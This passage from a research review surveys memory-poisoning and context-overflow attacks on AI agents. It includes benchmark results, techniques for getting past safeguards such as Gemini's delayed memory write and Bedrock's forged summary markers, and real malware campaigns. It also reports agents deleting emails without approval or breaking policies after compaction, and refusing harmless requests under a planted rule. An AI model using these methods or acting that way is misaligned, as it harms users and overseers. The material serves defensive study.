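The agents also acted on a false memory in their context more often when it was related to the task, 60 to 89 percent of the time compared with 6 to 17 percent on unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it resembles ordinary background to the task, because the agent can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

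They also calculated how often all three steps succeeded. On related tasks, this combined rate ranged across models from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for conversations and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions. On unrelated tasks, no model exceeded 5 percent. The combined rate can be lower than the separate averages suggest. GPT-5.4's averages for related agent tasks multiply to about 79 percent ($0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.83$), but no model's combined rate on those tasks exceeded 66.0 percent. This may be because the false memories a model writes most readily are not the ones it acts on most readily.

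MPBench tests only related tasks. After a successful write, the agent receives a question in the same subject area in a new session, and a judge checks whether its response follows the stored instruction. Dash and colleagues call the share of successful writes that the agent later follows the "retrieval success rate", although it measures changed behavior rather than retrieval. Multiplying this rate by the write rate for each kind of attack gives the share of all attempts that changed a later session.

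| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later behavior, if written | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: written | Hermes: later behavior, if written | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
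| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Poisoned skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |

The published average for changed behavior is 41.05 percent, but averaging the "overall" columns gives about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Most of the difference between the agents arises after the memory is written, because Hermes loads its memory into every session and OpenClaw has to search for it. The difference is clearest for the conditional command, which both agents stored in more than two thirds of cases but only Hermes usually acted on later.

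### Harm inside a task that succeeds

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if a specified consequence appears in the records of a simulated service. Finding the attacker's instruction in a reply doesn't establish that anything happened outside the conversation. In one example, an onboarding document for a new supplier gives temporary payment details, valid until the end of June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date. In July it pays an invoice into the obsolete account, although the July task doesn't mention the document.

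Researchers tested 310 memory-attack cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2 percent of cases. In 59.6 percent of those, the agent recalled it, adopted it and caused the specified consequence, so the complete attack succeeded in 50.3 percent of all cases. With the harness and model fixed, replacing the harness's built-in memory with another system changed the complete attack's success rate by up to 16.1 percentage points.

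The 84.2 percent figure comes from conditions fairly favorable to the attacker. Chen and colleagues assume that the malicious content has already reached the agent and that the task involves the memory interface. In some cases, the content is delivered as a direct instruction. The attacker may also know the workflow, the tools and the cues likely to trigger retrieval.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can change one decision in a small business task without making the agent fail or behave oddly, which users might notice. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. After the note is removed, the user asks for a summary, and the agent writes a complete one that names the wrong company.

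The benchmark has 288 cases: 192 use content such as files or calendar entries, and 96 use an instruction from a low-privilege collaborator. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the whole set three times. They separately recorded whether the agent adopted the attacker's choice, whether it completed the user's task, and whether its run contained an anomaly such as a loop or a contradiction.

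When indirect attacks reached memory, the agents adopted the attacker's choice in 59 to 76 percent of later tasks. On average across the four configurations, they adopted it in 55.71 percent of later tasks while also completing the task and doing nothing that was judged anomalous. These cases made up about four fifths of the successful attacks, so a user who checks only whether the report is finished would miss most of them.

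These percentages leave out attacks that never reached memory. Counting every indirect attempt lowers the adoption rate to between 49 and 63 percent. This is still high, but the exposure task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that fails to save the rule gets one more prompt in the same session. An agent would be less likely to save a rule from an email that merely passes through an inbox.

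Stealth also depended on the attacker's goal. Attempts to change a protected setting in a maintenance plan succeeded in 85 percent of later tasks after a memory write and produced an anomaly in only 2 percent. Attempts to raise the number of times an operation could repeat succeeded in 35 percent and produced an anomaly in 31 percent, probably because wasted repetitions are easier to see.

Smaller experiments without the second prompt varied one condition at a time. When the attacker's preferred product matched the user's request closely, OpenClaw with GPT-5 put it first in 45 percent of later rankings, compared with 20 percent when the match was poor. Time had a weaker effect. With Claude Code and GPT-5, adoption was 35 percent immediately after the exposure and 30 percent after four unrelated sessions. Hostile text led to adoption in 40 percent of tasks when it appeared in a webpage image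 and 42.5 percent when the same words were in plain text. A clean image still resulted in the attacker's ranking in 2.5 percent of tasks, so a small part of any such rate may be ordinary error.

### What happens over many sessions

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows one planted text through a series of ordinary tasks. It has 155 such series, called trajectories, each with 3 to 60 task sessions. In 93 of them, the agent does only one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or Slack messages). Another 31 mix all four. The last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories after loading the memory with 38 to 62 earlier conversations, about 500 messages on average.

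The planted text normally arrives in the first task session. The attacker wants the agent to do things such as send a particular email, recommend a particular hotel or transfer ten dollars to a given account. Each later task counts as affected or unaffected. Because the tasks come from an existing set of office chores, many have little to do with the planted text.

Yang and colleagues tuned the text to a memory system by giving a second model a description of how that system stores and retrieves entries. The model then revised the text over several rounds in a separate practice environment with different tasks and tools. This attacker knows more than the sender of an ordinary phishing email, but no more than someone could learn by installing open-source software and experimenting with it.

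The results for series within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, were as follows.

| Memory system | Text | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Ordinary | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| A-MEM | Tuned | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | Ordinary | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
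| Graphiti | Tuned | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | Ordinary | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Letta | Tuned | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Ordinary | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Mem0 | Tuned | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | Ordinary | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Memora | Tuned | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |

The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those after a failed write, so it corresponds to $wr$ rather than $r$. Multiplying it by the next column gives the share of tasks affected. Mem0 and Graphiti both have 8 percent for ordinary text, but for different reasons. Mem0 often fails to store the text but usually retrieves it once stored, while Graphiti nearly always stores it but leaves it out of two thirds of its search results.

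Tuning the planted text raised the share of later tasks affected by about 2 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta, with the other three systems in between. Most of Letta's increase came from the agent acting on the text more often after retrieving it. In some systems, the tuned text was also less conspicuous at the start. With Graphiti, the agent followed it in 4 percent of the sessions where it first appeared, compared with 23 percent for ordinary text. For all five systems, tuned text affected a larger share of later tasks than of first sessions, so a test that stopped after the first session would have underestimated its effect.

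Harm was concentrated in particular series, where it recurred in most of the remaining tasks. In the tuned Letta runs in the table, 46 percent of later tasks were affected. If each task had independently had that chance of harm, about 95 percent of series with these lengths would have contained at least one affected task, but only 51 percent did. Differences between kinds of work probably explain part of this concentration, since the planted goal and its success rate varied with them.

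When a series mixed several kinds of tasks, the planted text mostly affected the kind it was written for. The history columns in the next table show results for the same mixed series after the memory had filled with harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Target kind of work: tasks affected | Other work: tasks affected | All tasks affected | All tasks affected, after history | Series affected | Series affected, after history |
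|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

(Yang and colleagues don't say whether these runs used ordinary or tuned text. Letta's agent acted on retrieved text in 66 percent of tasks in the target kind of work, which is close to the tuned figure above.)

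Retrieval accounts for much of the fall after a long history. Memora retrieved the planted text in 74 percent of later tasks without the history and 44 percent with it. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 percent, perhaps because its existing memories influenced which new information reached the core notes that it loads every time. The agent didn't act on the text in any of the few sessions that retrieved it. These results agree with the health-record experiment, on a much larger scale and with a current model. Tests that start with an empty memory are therefore a poor guide to how an assistant behaves after months of use.

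A full memory doesn't reliably protect an agent, however. With Memora, 5.3 percent of later tasks were affected, but the mixed series average about 21 later tasks each, and almost half of the series contained at least one affected task. Another test placed the attack halfway through a series, after earlier tasks had put entries in memory. Tuned text then affected 7 percent of later tasks with Letta, down from 46 percent when it arrived at the start. With Mem0, it affected 25 percent, slightly more than at the start.

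In the longest mixed series, the share of affected tasks fell in four systems as more sessions passed after the attack. In Letta, it remained near 15 percent even more than 30 sessions later, as expected if the planted text had stayed in the core notes.

### Why the headline figures can't be ranked

The abstracts report 99.8 percent for sleeper memory poisoning and 50.46 percent for the attacks in MPBench. Both figures measure how often the attack wrote to memory, so they don't show that sleeper memory poisoning is twice as dangerous. The comparison changes if we convert each study's results, as far as possible, to the share of attempts or later tasks in which behavior changed.

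| Study | Headline figure | What it counts | Changed later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues | 53–62% | Wrong patient's data, empty memory | 0–7% with legitimate memories |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 99.8%; 60–89% | Writes on one model; actions on related tasks, if retrieved | 3–66% of related agent tasks |
| Dash and colleagues | 50.46%; 41.05% | Writes; changed behavior, if written | About 5% on OpenClaw, 43% on Hermes |
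| Chen and colleagues | 84.2%; 50.3% | Content that persists; complete attacks | 50.3% of cases |
| Wang and colleagues | 59–76%; 55.71% | Adoption, if written; adoption without visible failure | 49–63% of indirect attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 46% of series, ordinary text | At least one affected later task | 8–21% of later tasks |

The rates in the last column still can't be ranked, because the later tasks differ. Four of the studies follow the attack with a task written to match the planted memory. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent would misuse the memory given the opportunity, but it doesn't measure how often the opportunity comes up. In MemoryDojo, the later tasks don't depend on what the attacker planted, which probably explains much of its lower rate. If the planted memory concerns invoices and a company's agent sends them all day, the relevant figure is closer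 to the matched results.

The studies also assume different attackers. MINJA's attacker has an account on a shared agent, and the tuned attacks in MemoryDojo need a description of the target's memory system. In MPBench, much of the hostile content arrives in a block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted external data. That warning may make the write rate lower than it would be for an inbox or webpage without one.

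Results for one model also don't transfer reliably to another. Yang and colleagues reused the tuned texts from GPT-5.6-Luna on three other models, changing both the agent's model and the memory system's model. With Letta, the texts affected 46 percent of later tasks for Luna, 35 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 15 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. With Memora, they affected 30 percent for Luna and 49 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Switching from Luna to GPT-5.4-mini thus made attacks much less successful with Letta but more successful with Memora, so the attack rate depends on the combination of model and memory system.

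## What has been shown against real products, and what have attackers done?

The success rates above come mostly from agents that researchers set up for testing. For products in ordinary use, there are three kinds of evidence. Demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own account or agent, show that an attack is possible. Real-world attempts, such as a hidden instruction on a company's website, show that people outside research want to carry out these attacks. Confirmed harm means that an attacker planted an entry in the memory of a victim's agent and the victim suffered a loss because the agent acted on it. Demonstrations are plentiful and attempts are well documented, but there appears to be no well-documented public case of confirmed harm.

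### ChatGPT's memory, 2024

In Embrace The Red's post *ChatGPT*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could write to OpenAI's new memory feature. The easiest route was a shared Google Doc. The user only had to refer to it in a chat, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, which it then used in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first refused to call its memory tool while browsing. Rehberger got past this a few times, for instance by pairing the request to remember something with a request to draw a picture. He also found that a simple injection could delete all of a user's memories.

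ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that false memories affect every later conversation.

His next demonstration strengthened the objection. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, combined a planted memory with an older method of leaking data. A chat app fetches each image it displays from a web address, and that address can carry text. If the model writes an image address on the attacker's server and adds the user's last message to it, the app sends the attacker the message when it tries to load the image, which can be invisible. OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023,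 but it protected only the web app, and the macOS app later shipped still vulnerable.

The user had to open one hostile document or website in the macOS app. ChatGPT then saved to its memory an instruction to leak conversations this way, and from then on it sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in new chats instead of ending with the first.

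OpenAI fixed the app in version 1.2024.247, three months after Rehberger reported the full attack. The fix closed the route by which data left, but a website or document could still write to memory, so an attacker only needed to find another way to get data out. In *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware, the user shared a file with ChatGPT, which saved the attacker's instructions and carried them out before answering each new question. Radware also got data out through OpenAI's own servers and through images. *ZombieAgent* is separate from the Zombie Agents attack on agents that revise their own skills. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also lists persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, and warns that attackers could extract private information from users' memories.

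### Gemini's memory, 2025

When Rehberger turned to Gemini, Google had a defense in place that generally kept the assistant from calling certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how he got around this by making the memory write wait for an ordinary reply from the user, a technique that Dash and colleagues later classified as conditional command insertion.

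Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions, and asked Gemini for a summary. The summary included a condition for saving planted facts, which listed "yes" and "no" as triggers, and ended with an offer to say more. When he answered "yes", Gemini saved the facts, including that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Answering "no" was meant to have the same effect.

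Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The likelihood rating is partly justified, because the user has to upload a hostile file and keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved entry. But after the upload, the user only has to reply to a question, a condition that is easily met. Rehberger argued that the impact on an individual could still be significant. Google left open whether its product team would make a change. Rehberger promised to update his post if it did, and the post mentions no fix.

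### A poisoned session summary on Amazon Bedrock, 2025

In both of Rehberger's targets, the model called a memory tool during the chat. In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead attacked the summary that a model writes after the session ends.

The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read websites. They used Amazon's default prompts and gave each user a separate memory. The service put a summary of the user's goals and the assistant's actions into the system instructions of later sessions.

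The attack began with a web page about national parks and their nearest airports, with instructions hidden in its code. The attacker sent the link to the victim, who gave it to the assistant. The assistant fetched the page and answered normally. The hidden instructions targeted the summariser, so the victim saw nothing odd in the conversation.

The summariser's prompt encloses the conversation, including tool results, between a start marker and an end marker. The page contained a forged end marker, which made the text after it look like part of the summariser's own instructions. That text was an instruction to include the attacker's commands in the summary. A forged start marker followed, then an invented exchange between user and assistant that repeated the commands. The summary went into memory. In a later session, the assistant followed the commands and quietly sent the conversation history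 to the attacker's server through the tool it used to read web pages.

This attack relied heavily on the agent turning a tool result into a system instruction, as Hermes also does with its memory. Separate memories confined the damage to one user, but a developer can keep summaries for up to 365 days, so the effects of a single click could last a long time.

Unit 42 says this is not a vulnerability in Bedrock and attributes it to the unsolved problem of prompt injection. Amazon welcomed the research but replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Guardrails, an optional filter. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so the demonstration doesn't test Amazon's claim, and it applies most directly to developers who don't use a filter.

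### OpenClaw and Claude Code, 2026

A poisoned memory can also keep an agent from helping its user. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) implanted a fabricated policy rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory. In later sessions, the agent refused the user's harmless requests and cited the rule. A user is likely to notice that something is wrong but may not realize that an outsider caused it, since a refusal that cites a policy looks like caution. The paper lists the case among "real-world" threats, but Deng and colleagues carried out the attack themselves, and a single example doesn't show how often the method works.

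Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, a coding agent, that persisted across every project and session, and after the computer restarted. The agent then gave its user insecure advice. After working with Cisco, Anthropic removed the relevant capability from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler calls the method MemoryTrap and says that it reached other trusted instructions as well as the memory. He warns that one poisoned entry could spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. That is a reasonable fear where people share a memory store, but his warning about spread between users is a prediction, not a report of an observed case.

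### Companies that plant their own recommendations

The best evidence from outside research settings concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written to plant promotional entries in assistants' memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

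The user had to click a link, often a website button that offered to summarise the page with AI. Many assistants accept a web address that fills in the user's prompt. The button used such an address to ask the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included complete marketing copy for the assistant to store. If the attempt worked, the assistant would favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a code package called CiteMET, that made such buttons easy to add to a website.

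It is much less clear whether the attempts worked. Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't count successful writes or changed recommendations. In its own illustration, a fictional website did end up in the saved memories. The number 50 refers to different wordings, so we can't infer the number of victims from it. One wording may have reached thousands of people, or nobody may have clicked on it. The article's most alarming examples, an executive signing a large contract and a small firm losing its reserves, are hypothetical.

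Microsoft responded by filtering known injection patterns in its Copilot assistant, separating outside content from the user's instructions, and letting users inspect their memories. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviors. Separating content may help less against this technique, because the planted text arrives in the box where the user types and is therefore labeled as the user's. Even a model that respected every role label would have reason to obey it, unless the harness also recorded that the text came from a link.

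### Malware that writes to coding agents

Criminals have taken an interest in the files that coding agents load at startup. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that researchers at Socket, a company that monitors software packages, were tracking in May. The campaign used more than 34 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the public libraries from which programmers download JavaScript, Python and Rust code. The packages posed as developer tools and security scanners, and were built to steal cryptocurrency wallets and login credentials.

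TrapDoor also planted modified instruction files, including CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and a similar file for Cursor, another coding tool. The developer only had to install a package. Instruction files are a form of long-term memory, so this counts as an attempt at memory poisoning by real attackers, probably the clearest so far. It doesn't show that any assistant obeyed the files. Even if a victim's wallet was emptied, the package's ordinary malware could have done that without the assistant.

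Socket had reported a related campaign in February in *SANDWORM_MODE*. It found a worm, meaning malware that spreads itself, in at least 19 npm packages with names resembling those of legitimate ones. The worm stole credentials, infected code repositories, and added rogue tool servers to the configuration of AI coding assistants. A tool server offers an agent extra functions, and these contained hidden instructions for the assistant. Such an attack need not change the assistant's saved notes, but a configuration entry also outlasts the session, so the attack belongs to the same family under Xie and colleagues' broad definition of state.

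According to SC Media, Socket's researchers thought the worm's makers were still testing it, because a component meant to rewrite its code with a local language model was switched off. A related malicious tool, which the same actor published on February 17, still contained disabled destructive routines and comments explaining its purpose. Socket notified npm, GitHub and Cloudflare, and Cloudflare quickly removed the malicious programs running on its network.

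By July, Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) was describing a class of worms that use the configuration of coding assistants to persist and to spread through an organization's repositories. The files it lists include instruction files, which contain text that a model may or may not follow, and settings files, where some of these worms install hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, so the attacker doesn't need the model to follow any instructions. Reports that group instruction files and hooks together exaggerate how often attackers rely on a model following their text.

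### Is it still mainly a research technique?

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a November article in IT Pro, O'Flaherty (2026) reports the view of David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, that memory poisoning is still mainly demonstrated by researchers. This fits the evidence on the theft of conversations or money through an assistant's memory, since Rehberger, Radware and Unit 42 all staged their own attacks. It fits less well for promotion, where 31 companies had tried it by February, or for instruction files, which the attackers behind TrapDoor were already planting in May.

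News coverage can make the threat look more established than it is. O'Flaherty's article reports a warning from Forcepoint, another security company. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* sets out that warning as a threat model, and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* had already covered it in August. In the warning's central example, hidden text on a travel page leads an assistant to recommend a certain booking firm a month later. This is plausible and resembles what Microsoft found, but it is a scenario, and repeated coverage doesn't make it evidence of an incident. Many of the companies that publish such warnings also sell protection against the attacks. That doesn't make their demonstrations wrong, but it is a reason to check whether each account identifies a victim.

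Still, the lack of confirmed harm is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack, because few people would know to report it if poisoned memories were already changing what they buy. A ransomware victim knows about the attack the same day, but someone whose assistant recommends the wrong accounting software has little reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most successful attacks left the user's task complete with nothing visibly wrong. Companies that want a little more business also have no reason to make the effect conspicuous.

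## What is lost when the context overflows, and can an attacker choose it?

Overflow can remove text that an agent needs, whereas memory poisoning adds text that it should not have. *Context window overflow*, a July 2024 post on the AWS security blog, is an early account of overflow as a security problem. It describes the context window as a queue in which, once it is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. In its example, a 20-token window begins with the operator's instruction to be a helpful bot. A user's long input, which contains conflicting instructions, pushes out the operator's text, and the bot insults the user before answering.

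This picture no longer fits most agents, because the harness usually does the truncating and often keeps the operator's system text. AWS is still right that developers often set a limit well below the model's own, so an application can overflow even if its model has a very large window. But its demonstration of retrieving sensitive information is weak, because the model could easily have made up the data. The prompt repeated a meaningless string 10,000 times, and the model printed a table of what AWS presents as other users' names, such as John Doe and Jane Smith.

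### A rule that becomes the oldest message

Take a harness that drops the oldest turns and has a window of 8,000 tokens. It protects 500 tokens of system text and reserves 1,000 for the model's answer, which leaves 6,500 for the conversation. The user opens with a 50-token rule, for instance never to write to anyone outside the company, and the work then proceeds in turns of 700 tokens. The rule survives $n$ turns as long as

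$$50 + 700n \le 6{,}500.$$

Nine turns bring the total to 6,350 tokens, which fits. The tenth brings it to 7,050, which is over the limit, so the harness deletes the oldest message, the rule. That frees only 50 tokens, so the harness also deletes the first turn.

One large tool result can remove the rule much sooner. After three turns the conversation holds 2,150 tokens, so any result longer than 4,350 tokens pushes the rule out. At four characters per token, that is about 17,400 characters, the length of a long web article. An attacker who writes the article controls its length, and the article needn't contain any instruction that a filter could find. But the harness deletes the oldest messages first, so the attacker can influence when the rule disappears but can't remove only a chosen message.

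### When a summary leaves the rule out

A summariser may drop a 50-token rule even though keeping it would take up little space. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had lost an instruction this way. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her report that it tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

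No attacker was involved, and the explanation comes from Yue herself. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this case experimentally in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running GPT-OSS-120B tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message that told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

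Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) whose summaries had lost the rule, and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A summary can also change the agent's task as well as omit the rule. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail.

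### Nine rules and seven models

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether this happens with other models and other rules. Each scenario starts with a rule, continues with harmless work until the history is long enough to compact, and ends with a request that the agent would naturally complete by breaking the rule. The request includes all the data the agent needs, so an agent that declines probably does so because of the rule rather than for lack of information. The agent answers with one tool call, and a program checks the call for the prohibited effect, such as a recipient outside the permitted domain.

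Five of the rules are organisational policies that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to: no email to outside addresses, email only in English, a set channel for status reports, one approved server region, and a $100 spending limit. The other four are safety norms against deleting production data, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs. Seven models each ran all nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 27 per combination of model and condition.

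| Model | Violations, no rule given | Violations, rule visible | Violations, after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Without any rule (first column), agents took the prohibited action about half the time, so the 30 percent rate after compaction (last column) means that compaction undid well over half of what the rules had achieved. DeepSeek and Kimi took the action more often after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen thinks the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the policy. That may be so, but for DeepSeek the difference is 16 episodes against 10, which could easily be chance. The evidence for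 the overall effect is stronger, because in a larger run with five of the models and 54 episodes per cell, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 31 to 43.

### Finding the cause

Chen had a judge model check whether summaries from five of the models still contained the rule. These included summaries from the attacks described below. No agent broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but agents broke it in 38 percent of the 315 episodes where it was missing. A cruder check, which searched all seven models' summaries for keywords, gave corresponding rates of 1 and 43 percent.

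Those figures are still only a correlation, since the tasks that make a rule easy to lose might also be the ones that make it tempting to break. A further test with GLM-5.1 deals with this. GLM never broke a visible rule, even in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the cause. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60 percent of trials. Chen then put the rule back into the same summary, and violations fell to zero. (Reinserting rules word for word after every compaction, a defense that Chen calls Constraint Pinning, had the same result with all seven models.)

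To find out why GLM did so well in the main run, where each model both wrote the summary and acted on it, Chen split the two jobs between different models. Each figure below comes from 15 trials with the organisational rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM was safe because it wrote good summaries. Working from DeepSeek's summaries, GLM broke the rule in about half the trials, Claude in a third, and DeepSeek in nearly all. The summariser matters more than the agent, but a cautious agent makes up for some of what the summary omits. The table therefore doesn't fully support Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent.

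Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisational policies but by only 6 for the safety norms. Models are trained to refuse some dangerous requests, so an agent that has lost the rule about social security numbers will still usually decline to disclose one. It has no such training about which server region the company has approved. A safety test that used only obviously dangerous requests would miss most of the problem.

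The channel through which a rule arrived also affected whether models followed it after compaction. Chen gave three models the same organisational policies through different channels and then compacted the history. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool, such as one that loads a policy document. It didn't rise when the policy was in system text that the harness protected. Repeated compaction increased violations further, from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds.

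Chen also tested components from real agent frameworks, with 20 trials for each result. A summarising memory built in LangGraph, a toolkit for agents, raised DeepSeek's violation rate from zero to 65 percent. With LangMem, a related memory library, the rate was 95 percent for DeepSeek and 70 percent for GLM, which had never broken a rule after compaction in Chen's main run. Evidently, a model that summarises well under one framework's settings may not do so under another's. A buffer in Microsoft's AutoGen keeps only recent messages, so it always dropped the policy, and DeepSeek then broke it every time. In an OpenAI toolkit that received a ready-made summary, the rate was 35 percent, but this tested how the agent used the summary, not any compaction by OpenAI.

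All of this took place in a sandbox, where Chen's program inspected the tool calls but never carried them out. Most experimental cells are also small, and the summaries were unusually short. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. A product that allows its summariser several pages may lose fewer rules.

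### How many rules survive in longer sessions

In their larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 user rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether the rule was still in the compacted version. The summaries could be longer but had far more to cover, and on average 17 percent of the rules survived. Language-model summarisers kept a rule slightly more often when users marked it as an important constraint or said it applied for the rest of the session, and they usually did better with rules stated near the end. In much shorter histories of 10,000 tokens, some summarisers kept about 90 percent of the rules.

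The 17 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. The chat histories joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics to reach the required length, so it is understandable that a summariser would drop a remark from the first one. The summarisers were also mostly small or medium-sized open-weight models. Still, Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, using records of the coding sessions that resolved those issues, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent of the rules.

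In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used stronger models on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program, and the opening message contains three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no solution that merely wraps or derives from the original. Although the summariser had instructions to include user constraints that should persist, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth was missing about two.

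The harness writes each summary from the one before it, so a rule that has gone can't come back unless somebody restates it. The models differed enormously. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. (Some of the apparent decline over a run may come from this difference, because the models that compact most often contribute most of the late summaries.)

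Salle and colleagues then examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions in which real users had worked with Claude Code. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, or 75.5 percent according to a second judge model. Summaries omitted only 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues' explanation is convincing. The agent can see what it is building from the half-finished program on disk, but it can't find anything there about the user telling it not to touch the billing code.

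The gap between 28.6 and 81 percent arises partly because the sessions with real users used different models, and partly because over a third of the instructions in them were product requirements, which summarisers rarely lose. For prohibitions in those sessions, a loss of about one in three at a single compaction seems a reasonable estimate.

### Whether a lost rule becomes a broken one

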